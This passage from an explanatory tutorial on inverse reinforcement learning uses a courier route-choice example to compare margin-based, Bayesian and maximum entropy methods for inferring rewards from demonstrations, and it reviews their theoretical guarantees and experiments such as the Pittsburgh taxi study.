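| Hong and colleagues, worst case | Policy, around the recorded actions | Distance between the weights | Tiny mistakes can cause large errors |
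| Hong and colleagues, with conditions | Policy, on average | Squared distance between the weights | Error is at most proportional to the mistake |

These results are compatible, partly because they measure error differently. Suppose one courier values route A at 0.01 more than route B, and another values B at 0.01 more than A. Under the softmax rule, the first takes A on 50.25 per cent of trips and the second on 49.75 per cent, so a very small modelling error could lead an analyst to confuse them. Skalse and Abate's distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the overall size of the rewards, is 1 for these two reward functions because they rank the routes in opposite orders. Under Hong and colleagues' measure, the two are almost identical. An analyst who chose the wrong route for either courier would lower that courier's reward by only 0.01 per trip.

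Skalse and Abate also consider every possible reward, including very strange ones. A reward can contain large terms that cancel out over time under one discount factor, as a later section explains. If the analyst assumes 0.98 when the true factor is 0.99, a term of 1,000 leaves a remainder of 10, which could outweigh everything the demonstrator cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, the distance is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, the point at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

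Rust's reward for bus engines had only two weights and could not include such terms, which may be why changing the discount factor to 0.98 made so little difference. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but then someone who knows the domain has to make sure that the restricted set still contains the true reward.

Hong and colleagues' worst case depends on an unlikely coincidence. Their demonstrator follows the analyst's model except in a tiny interval around each recorded action, where a quirk makes that action far more likely under one particular reward. The demonstrator's policy barely differs from the model overall, but the analyst has seen only actions inside those intervals and so infers the wrong reward.

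Their positive result rules out such cases with two conditions. Only one reward may fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount, c, as the weights change. This gives the fit a single clear peak. Then:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and assumed probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that it is unclear how often the second condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where that condition fails.

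Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 in the believed dynamics, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 400. A divergence of 5 would already mean that the model typically gives the demonstrator's actions about 1/150 of their true probability.

Their experimental results were more encouraging than this limit. In simulated grids and a moon-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the divergence when demonstrators misjudged the dynamics. The pattern was similar for short-sighted demonstrators in the grids and for half-trained ones in the game.

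They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, then inferred the position of the landing pad using a series of models that ranged from near-optimal play to this human policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This shows that a better model of the demonstrator can help, though the reward had only one unknown number. It doesn't show how to find a better model, because the researchers improved theirs by mixing in the human policy itself, which an analyst would not normally have.

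### When a bias helps

A perfectly rational courier with the penalties from the first section would take route B every time. We could then infer from the log that avoiding a school street is worth at least 2 minutes, but not how much more. The real courier chose less consistently, and the frequency of each second-best choice shows how much worse it is, which made it possible to estimate the value at 2.8 minutes.

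In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that many biases can be informative in this way. They represented each bias as a change to one part of the calculation of long-run value. For example, an optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person uses too low a discount factor. They then simulated people with each bias in 20 small random decision problems and calculated the probability that an observer who knew the bias would assign to the true reward.

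At some strength, seven of the eight kinds of bias allowed better inference than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Optimism helped most, at one particular strength. Many other strengths made inference worse, so a bias can help, but only if the observer models it correctly.

In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so their behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver's behaviour does reveal it, because they start to overtake if they like speed and stay in lane if they don't.

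Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisily rational sometimes gave a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias still worked better than assuming noisy rationality, even when its strength was known only approximately. A psychologist who knows that drivers in some situation tend to be short-sighted may therefore help, even without knowing exactly how short-sighted they are.

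### Demonstrators who are still learning

A new courier tries routes they later abandon, so their early trips are weaker evidence of their preferences than their later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, under two assumptions.

The first is that the learner's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one. But the observer cannot infer how good the other options are. A courier who takes route B every day may think it far better than the others or think all routes equally good.

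The second assumption is that the learner follows the softmax rule and that their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. For repeated single choices, if the observer knows β, they can use the share of times the learner has taken each option so far:

r(a) = (1/β) × (ln share of a − average of ln share over all options) + a constant

With β = 1, the courier's routes differ by the same amounts as in the earlier tabular reward. Early experiments distort the shares, but they matter less as the log grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner improves quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely takes some option, as with route C. For sequences of decisions, the method recovers Q-values, and the analyst must still work out the rewards from them.

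These proofs are about idealised learners, and they don't show that a real courier resembles either one. The observer also needs to know β and cannot get it from the log. In practice, a dispatcher who knows how long newcomers take to settle into their routes could tell the analyst how many of their first weeks to leave out.

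## Fitting by margins and feature matching

The first IRL methods assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Fitting then means finding a reward that makes the recorded behaviour optimal. Many rewards usually do, so each method needs a rule for choosing among them, and the result depends on that rule as well as on the demonstrations.

### When a known policy is optimal

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, in which the analyst knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, there are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state. R is a list of each state's reward, and V is a list of each state's value. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities for the demonstrator's actions, with one row for each state, and Pₐ is the corresponding table for some other action a.

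The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. An action can't change the reward of the state the demonstrator is already in, so it matters only through what follows. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof in a few lines: the demonstrator's action is best if it leads to at least as much expected value as any alternative, or P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives the condition on the rewards:

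(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every other action a

The policy is optimal if and only if R satisfies this condition. Suppose that between jobs the courier chooses each hour whether to spend the next one at the depot or the hospital, and always chooses the hospital. The condition then reduces to R(hospital) ≥ R(depot), whatever the discount factor. This gives the direction of the preference but not its size.

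A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero. So does any reward that is equal in every state. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this problem. A zero reward is useless for training, since every policy is optimal under it, including ones the demonstrator would never follow.

### Choosing a reward by its margin

Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the demonstrator's action is clearly better than the next best one:

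maximise Σ (value gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best) − λ Σ |R(s)|, with both sums over all states

The reward must also satisfy the optimality condition, and no single reward may exceed a fixed size. Without that limit, doubling every reward would double every gap, and the maximum would be infinite. All the constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem quickly. The λ term penalises the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states.

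The analyst has to choose λ. In the waiting example, with rewards limited to the range −1 to 1, any λ below 2 gives a reward of 1 for the hospital and −1 for the depot. If λ is above 2, the preference for simplicity is too strong and both rewards are zero, which is the useless answer again.

The courier's routes show how much the margin rule can add. Suppose a perfectly consistent courier takes route B on every trip, and recall that w₁ is the penalty per minute and w₂ the penalty per school street. The advantages of B are:

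B over A: 2w₂ − 4w₁

B over C: 4w₁

As the previous section noted, such trips show only that a driver treats a school street as equivalent to at least 2 minutes of travel. Suppose we require the weights to sum to 1 and make the smaller of the two advantages as large as possible. The two advantages are then equal, which gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8. The rule alone therefore sets the equivalent at 4 minutes.

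The result also depends on options nobody used. Suppose there is also a route D that takes 15 minutes and passes no school streets, and the courier never takes it. B's advantage over D is only w₁, so the rule now gives weights of 0.286 and 0.714. The estimated trade-off falls to 2.5 minutes per school street, even though the courier's avoidance of D provides no information about schools.

### Features, trajectories and the first experiments

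With infinitely many states, the analyst can't list a reward for each, so Ng and Russell's second method represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. Values are then weighted sums too, so the problem stays linear, and the program checks the condition on a sample of states. But there may be no weighted sum of the chosen features that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal everywhere. leeyngdo (2024), in *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)*, gives the solution, which is to let the program violate the condition with a penalty proportional to the violation.

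The third method needs only recorded trajectories. It uses them to estimate the demonstrator's discounted total of each feature, then compares these totals with those of a randomly generated policy. It picks feature weights that score the demonstrator above the comparison policy, finds the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the comparison and repeats. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The original algorithm was an important first step but not very practical or efficient, according to teaching slides from Brown University (2024).

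Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, re-created the paper's three tests. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent travelled from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, and 30 per cent of its moves went in a random direction. Given the policy and the dynamics, the method inferred a reward close to the true one.

The second test was "mountain car", a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until it arrives. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of position, and it captured the structure of the true reward. The third test used trajectories from a continuous version of the grid, where each move covered a fifth of the width plus some noise. Shaz-5 calls the resulting solutions reasonable.

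These results were judged by eye, on small problems. The grid also suited the method, because the λ term favours rewards like the one The Gradient shows from the original paper, in which only one square has any value. A courier who slightly dislikes many streets would be a harder case.

### Matching what the demonstrator accumulates

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) changed the goal from recovering the true reward to finding a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's.

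Their method relies on feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy accumulates:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + … ]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value, whatever the weights are. This means the learner can match the demonstrator's performance by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, without knowing the weights.

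An approximate match is enough. Suppose the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the sizes of the true weights sum to at most 1. Then:

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ε

Abbeel and Ng find such a policy with a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
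3. Stop if t is no larger than ε.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for those weights, add it to the set and return to step 2.

The final set may contain no single policy that matches the demonstrator. The program can mix several policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Alternatively, a person can pick an acceptable policy from the set, and with k features they never need to inspect more than k + 1.

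Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to:

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

They also give a number of demonstrations sufficient for the result to hold with high probability. Both figures are very cautious. For 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 5 per cent of the largest possible value, the proofs allow for about 260,000 rounds and, for 95 per cent confidence, about 400,000 demonstrations. The experiments needed far fewer of both.

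In 2008, Schapire and his colleagues replaced the loop with one linear programme for the whole search, which ran up to 100 times faster in their experiments and produced a single policy instead of a mixture.

### Same performance, different rewards

The courier's original log of 6 trips by A, 12 by B and 2 by C shows why the loop's weights may differ from the courier's own. The averages to match are 13.2 minutes and 0.6 school streets per trip.

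Suppose the loop starts with a policy of always taking A. The courier averages more minutes and fewer school streets than this policy, so the first weights reward long trips, and the best policy is C. The next weights penalise both features, with one school street counting as much as 4 minutes, and the best policy is B. A mixture of 30 per cent A, 60 per cent B and 10 per cent C matches the courier's averages exactly, so the loop stops.

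If the loop starts from B, it ends with the same mixture, but the last weights it finds reward both extra minutes and passing schools. An analyst who read those weights as preferences would conclude that the courier likes both, when the courier actually wants to avoid them. The policy still performs exactly as well as the courier under any penalties for the two features. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward.

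The guarantee also covers only the features on the list. If minutes were the only feature and the loop started from A, it would mix 60 per cent A with 40 per cent C. The average time would match the courier's, but the van would pass an average of 1.2 school streets per trip, twice as many as the courier did. Abbeel and Ng prove that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward that the features fail to capture in any state. This limit is reassuring when the missing factor is minor, but too loose to be useful when the demonstrator cares a great deal about it.

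### A large grid and five ways of driving

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions had a positive reward, and 30 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Copying the expert's recorded actions, and moving at random in unfamiliar squares, required far more demonstrations. The method needed even fewer when the researchers gave it a list of the regions that had any reward, without the amounts. A domain specialist could often supply this information.

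The second experiment used a simulated motorway. The car travelled faster than the rest of the traffic and could change lanes or leave the road, but it couldn't slow down. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

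| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

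The learned policies reproduced each style recognisably, though not always closely. The driver who tried to hit cars spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, and the learned policy spent 32 per cent there.

Most of the weights make sense. The last two drivers collided equally often, but only one was trying to. The weight on collisions is large for that driver and close to zero for the other. Other weights are less informative. The first driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, yet the two lanes received almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The experiment had no true reward to compare the weights with, so the evidence for them is that they look plausible to people who already know the driving styles.

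### Maximum margin planning

Outdoor robots have to plan routes across many different maps. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presents a method that learns from examples, each with a map, a start, a goal and a person's route. The method searches for one set of weights that makes the person's route the best on every map, so that a planner can use the same weights on a new map.

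Earlier methods demanded the same margin over every alternative, whether it was nearly right or disastrous. Ratliff and colleagues scale the margin by how bad the alternative is:

value of the person's route + ζ ≥ value of any other route + loss of that route

The loss might be the number of places the other route visits that the person's did not. The other route must then score worse than the person's by a margin that grows with the number of such places. The slack ζ lets an example fall short of its margin, but adds a penalty. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, the method chooses a set that balances small weights against small slack.

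To fit the weights, a program makes the places with high loss artificially attractive, then plans a route on each map with any fast planner. If the planned route differs from the person's, the program shifts the weights towards the features on the person's route and away from those on the planned one. It can also learn from one correction at a time. If some set of weights satisfies every margin, the total loss then grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of corrections.

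The choice of loss can change the inferred trade-off. For the courier who always takes B, equal losses of 1 for A and C give penalties of 0.25 per minute and 1 per school street, so one school street counts as much as 4 minutes, as before. If a dispatcher considers wrongly taking A three times as bad as wrongly taking C, the penalty per school street doubles to 2, and one school street counts as much as 8 minutes. The dispatcher may want that trade-off in a self-driving van, but it would be a mistake to report it as the courier's preference, because the courier's trips are the same in both cases.

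Ratliff and colleagues welcome this kind of influence and describe other ways to include expert knowledge. An expert can provide a starting guess for the weights, which the method changes only as far as the examples require. They can mark particular actions as bad, which forces a large margin over them. They can also impose a rule, such as requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

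In one test, the features came from the colours in a satellite image. A single example route along a road trained the planner to follow roads in a different part of the image, and a single route through trees trained it to stay among trees. A second test used laser measurements taken from a helicopter. On ground outside the training examples, the planner kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass, and its routes were often close to those a person had drawn.

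The researchers compared this with two alternatives. The first, a classifier that predicted the next step, was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor, as expected when errors compound. For the second, a trainer labelled areas as low, medium or high cost. The trainer understood the planner and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. The trainer's maps looked right, but the routes were significantly worse. This supports the view that people can demonstrate trade-offs better than they can state them, although the comparison used one set of terrain data and apparently one trainer.

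The early versions all used weighted sums of features, which someone still had to design. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) extended the method to build new features during training and applied it to outdoor vehicles and legged robots.

### The trouble with noisy demonstrations

Fitting by margins works best when the demonstrator is consistent. The courier's real log includes all three routes, so only the zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition when it is applied strictly to every trip.

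The slack in maximum margin planning avoids this, but it discards most of the information in the counts. With equal losses, an objective that grows in proportion to the slack, and only a slight preference for small weights, fitting the log gives penalties of 0.25 and 1, the same as for a courier who took B all twenty times.

| Trips by A, B and C | Price of a school street, margin method | Price of a school street, softmax rule |
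| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 20, 0 | 4 minutes | More than 2 minutes, with no single value |
| 6, 12, 2 | 4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 2, 12, 6 | 4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The margin method gives 4 minutes for any log in which the courier took route B on more than half the trips. It tolerates the other trips as violations, whereas the softmax rule uses how often the courier took each route.

Matching feature expectations does use the counts, through the averages, but more than one policy can match those averages. With route D added, many mixtures of the four routes average 13.2 minutes and 0.6 school streets. Some never use D and others use it often. The guarantee applies equally to all of them, so it doesn't help forecast traffic on D.

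Two lines of work replaced the margin with probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions into a probability distribution over rewards, so the analyst could see how uncertain the reward remained given the data. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled real drivers, whose recorded routes were noisy and imperfect. Their method assigns a probability to every possible route and keeps the earlier methods' performance guarantees.

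## Fitting by probability with Bayesian and maximum entropy methods

A margin method returns one reward without showing how much better the demonstrations support it than other rewards. Bayesian methods measure that support directly. Maximum entropy methods also return a single reward, but an analyst can forecast behaviour from the probabilities they assign to it.

### Updating a belief about a new courier

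Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each of an expert's actions as evidence about the reward. The analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability of each reward before seeing any demonstrations. A behavioural model supplies the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under each reward. Bayes' theorem combines them into a posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations:

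P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose a second courier joins the depot. Hypothesis 1 is that this courier has the same penalties as the first, 0.448 per minute and 1.242 per school street. Hypothesis 2 is that the penalty per minute is the same but there is no penalty for school streets. Under the softmax rule, the probability that the courier takes route B is 0.60 under hypothesis 1 and 0.14 under hypothesis 2, so observing one such trip multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by 4.3.

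An analyst who began with even odds would now give hypothesis 1 a probability of 81 per cent. But the dispatcher may know that only about one courier in ten takes schools into account. If the analyst starts from 10 per cent instead, the same trip raises the probability to only 32 per cent.

| Trips seen, all by B | Hypothesis 1, even prior | Hypothesis 1, dispatcher's prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
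| 1 | 81% | 32% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

The dispatcher's knowledge matters most when there are few records. But if the prior gives a reward function a probability of exactly zero, no number of trips can raise it.

The prior can also change how a program acts. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior is the best policy for the average reward. After one trip by B, the average penalty per school street is 1.01 with the even prior and 0.40 with the dispatcher's. A self-driving van acting for this courier would take route B in the first case and route A in the second.

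In practice the candidates usually form a continuous range. For the first courier, a flat prior and the 20 trips give a penalty of about 0.45 per minute (standard deviation 0.19) and about 1.24 per school street (standard deviation 0.50). If one penalty is too high, the other probably is too, so the exchange rate between them is relatively more certain, at 2.8 minutes per school street with a standard deviation of 0.6. These rough figures come from approximating the posterior as bell-shaped.

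### Priors for longer tasks

Ramachandran and Amir apply Boltzmann rationality to sequences of actions. They assume the expert follows one fixed policy and isn't still exploring, so they multiply the probabilities of all the recorded actions.

They wanted more than one answer because different rewards can explain the same action. For example, an expert's action in a certain state might lead back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in any of the three states could explain the choice.

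They suggest different priors for different beliefs about the task:

| Belief about the task | Prior on the rewards |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing is known beyond an upper and lower limit | Uniform between the limits |
| Most states hardly matter | Gaussian or Laplacian, with a peak at zero |
| A few goals matter and other states have low rewards | Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range |
| Similar states have related rewards | Ising, which links the rewards of neighbouring states |

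They tested the Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, on simulated adventure games. A player explored a dungeon for treasure, and each state recorded the player's position and facts such as whether a door was locked. Whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the player is picking up the treasure, so two states that differ only in the lock should have similar rewards. When the Ising prior included this knowledge, the inferred rewards were significantly closer to the true ones than with a uniform or Gaussian prior.

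The logarithm of the Laplacian prior includes a penalty proportional to Σ |R(s)|, the same sum that Ng and Russell's margin method multiplies by λ. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the expert's policy is optimal and the analyst knows all of it, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so choosing λ amounts to choosing a prior.

A prior also keeps estimates finite. If the courier's two trips on C are errors in the log, the remaining 18 trips put no upper limit on the penalty per minute. With a Laplacian prior of scale 1 on both penalties, the most probable value is 0.67. Making the prior ten times as wide raises it to 1.27, so the estimate depends largely on the prior. The exchange rate changes much less, from 2.4 to 2.3 minutes.

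### Sampling the posterior

The posterior rarely has a convenient formula, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible reward. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this sum by taking a random walk among rewards. At each step, their program proposes a small change to the reward and accepts it if the new reward is more probable. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one. The constant cancels in this ratio. In the long run, the walk visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean.

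Calculating Q* for each proposal requires solving a planning problem. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, keeps the best policy for the current reward and replans only when the proposed change makes some other action better. They prove that, with a uniform prior and for a given accuracy, the number of steps needed grows no faster than the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows, and at a fixed β, such small rewards mean that the demonstrator chooses almost at random.

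In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the method inferred more accurate rewards and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's method. Both demonstrators were imperfect, since one had not finished learning and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

Bayesian IRL has been difficult to scale. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) then made each step of the walk need much less computation and extended this kind of sampling to continuous states. But *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that work that has scaled IRL to real-world settings generally still learns a single reward. Users then can't guard against other plausible rewards or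 see where more demonstrations would help most.

### Choosing among policies that match the averages

With route D available (15 minutes, no school streets), many mixtures of routes match the courier's averages of 13.2 minutes and 0.6 school streets, so feature matching alone cannot choose among them. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum entropy IRL, which chooses the mixture with the highest entropy, −Σ P ln P, following a principle that E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957.

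| Mixture | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never uses D | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Never uses C | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Maximum entropy | 30% | 42% | 4% | 24% | 1.20 |

All three mixtures match the averages. The first two also leave out a route entirely, which the averages don't justify. The maximum entropy mixture spreads the trips as evenly as the averages allow.

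This cautious choice can still be wrong. If D had been open throughout the log and the courier had never taken it, the method would forecast the same 24 per cent, because it uses only the averages. An analyst who compared the forecast with the actual trips would notice the mismatch and could ask the dispatcher what is wrong with D.

### From entropy to a softmax rule

Let P(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ, f(τ) its feature totals and f̄ the demonstrated averages. When actions have certain outcomes, the problem is:

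maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The usual technique for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, puts a price on violating each constraint. Here the prices are w, with one number per feature, and μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) must be zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives:

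P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all trajectories. The result is the softmax rule with β = 1, and the Lagrange multipliers w are the reward weights. The derivation does not assume that people choose this way. An earlier section discussed whether they do.

The same weights also make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a demonstration, and its slope as the weights change, are:

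L(w) = w · f̄ − ln Z

slope of L = f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The slope of L is the demonstrated features minus the features expected under the model. It is zero exactly when the two match, so maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same answer. L also has no local maxima below its global maximum, so a program can start anywhere and move uphill to the best fit.

For the courier's original three routes, start with both weights at zero. The model then takes each route equally often and expects 14 minutes and 0.667 school streets per trip, while the courier averaged 13.2 and 0.6. Both differences are negative, so both weights turn negative. (The reward here is w · f, so a penalty appears as a negative weight.) With a step size of 0.1:

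| | Weight per minute | Weight per school street | Expected minutes | Expected school streets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 14.0 | 0.667 |
| After one step | −0.080 | −0.007 | 13.18 | 0.881 |
| At the end | −0.448 | −1.242 | 13.2 | 0.600 |

After the first step, the expected time is almost right, but the model's routes pass too many schools because the new penalty on minutes makes route A more likely. The next step therefore lowers the school-street weight much more. After several hundred steps of this size, the weights settle at the values from the first section.

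### Longer sequences and their cost

A road network has far too many routes to list. The standard algorithm instead works through the states, repeating three steps:

1. In the backward pass, it starts from the end of the task and computes V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)) for each state, summed over the actions, where Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
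2. In the forward pass, it starts from the initial states and follows this policy, adding up the discounted probability of reaching each state and taking each action. These totals give the expected features.
3. In the update, it adds to the weights a small multiple of the demonstrated features minus the expected features.

Every update requires solving a planning problem, so the analyst must have a complete list of states and know the dynamics. If any state could lead to any other, the number of operations in one backward sweep would be proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A sweep over a road map takes far fewer operations because each road segment connects to only a few others.

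Gleave and Toyer show that the likelihood version also works when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum. The feature-matching argument no longer applies then, but they note that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### When outcomes are random

The derivation above assumes that the demonstrator controls which trajectory occurs. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled uncertain outcomes approximately by multiplying exp(w · f(τ)) by the probability of each random transition, assuming that randomness had only a limited effect on behaviour.

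Gleave and Toyer give an example where it has a large effect. A safe path always leads to a reward of 1. A shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and a reward of −100 otherwise. With no discounting, the 2008 formula values the shortcut by averaging exponentials:

ln(½ e¹ + ½ e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 0.31

The safe path is worth 1, so the model takes the shortcut a third of the time, even though the shortcut's average reward is −49.5 and a sensible demonstrator would almost never take it. Making the bad outcome worse barely changes how often the model takes the shortcut, because the exponential of that outcome's reward is already close to zero. No penalty on the bad outcome, however large, could therefore explain a demonstrator who always takes the safe path.

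The formula treats chance outcomes as if the demonstrator could influence them. In the model, almost all trips by the shortcut end well, though in reality half would end badly. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of its outcomes, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knew at the time:

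causal entropy = E[ −Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed over the time steps t

Maximising this quantity subject to matching features gives the backward pass described above, which averages the values instead of their exponentials. The shortcut is then worth −49.5, and the model almost never takes it. When outcomes are certain, the two versions are identical.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error over all demonstrator behaviours that match the feature averages. They measure error by the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's actions. They tested the method on five deliberately imperfect recordings of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller, while the maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the recordings under the true cost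 function.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the 2008 formula exactly, as the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to the dynamics while matching the features. This makes the formula less arbitrary, but it can still describe behaviour that no policy could produce. They also found that the published algorithms calculated the expected features only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this. In their experiments, calculating them exactly recovered rewards better.

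Causal entropy became the standard choice, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method mainly on a real version of the courier's problem. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the records to a road map and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

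The map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The outcome of each move was certain, so the problem with random outcomes did not arise. The 22 features measured the miles driven by road type, speed level and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The researchers fitted one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. To save time, they considered only reasonably good routes between each start and destination.

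They compared the method with three others. The first predicted the fastest route from road speeds, and the second was maximum margin planning. The third used Boltzmann rationality, as Ramachandran and Amir did, and predicted either the most likely route or the one with the highest total reward under its fitted weights.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
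| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The 78.8 per cent is the average share of each route's distance that the prediction matched, although Rawat and Rust describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths. The method matched at least 90 per cent of the route's distance on only 53 per cent of trips. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent of the distance, so the fitted preferences added about 6 percentage points.

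The maximum entropy model improved on the Boltzmann model by only about 1 point in distance, though the improvement was statistically significant. The difference in log-probability was larger, with the maximum entropy model typically giving the drivers' actual routes almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann model did. Some of this difference may come from considering only reasonable routes, since fewer alternatives then share the probability.

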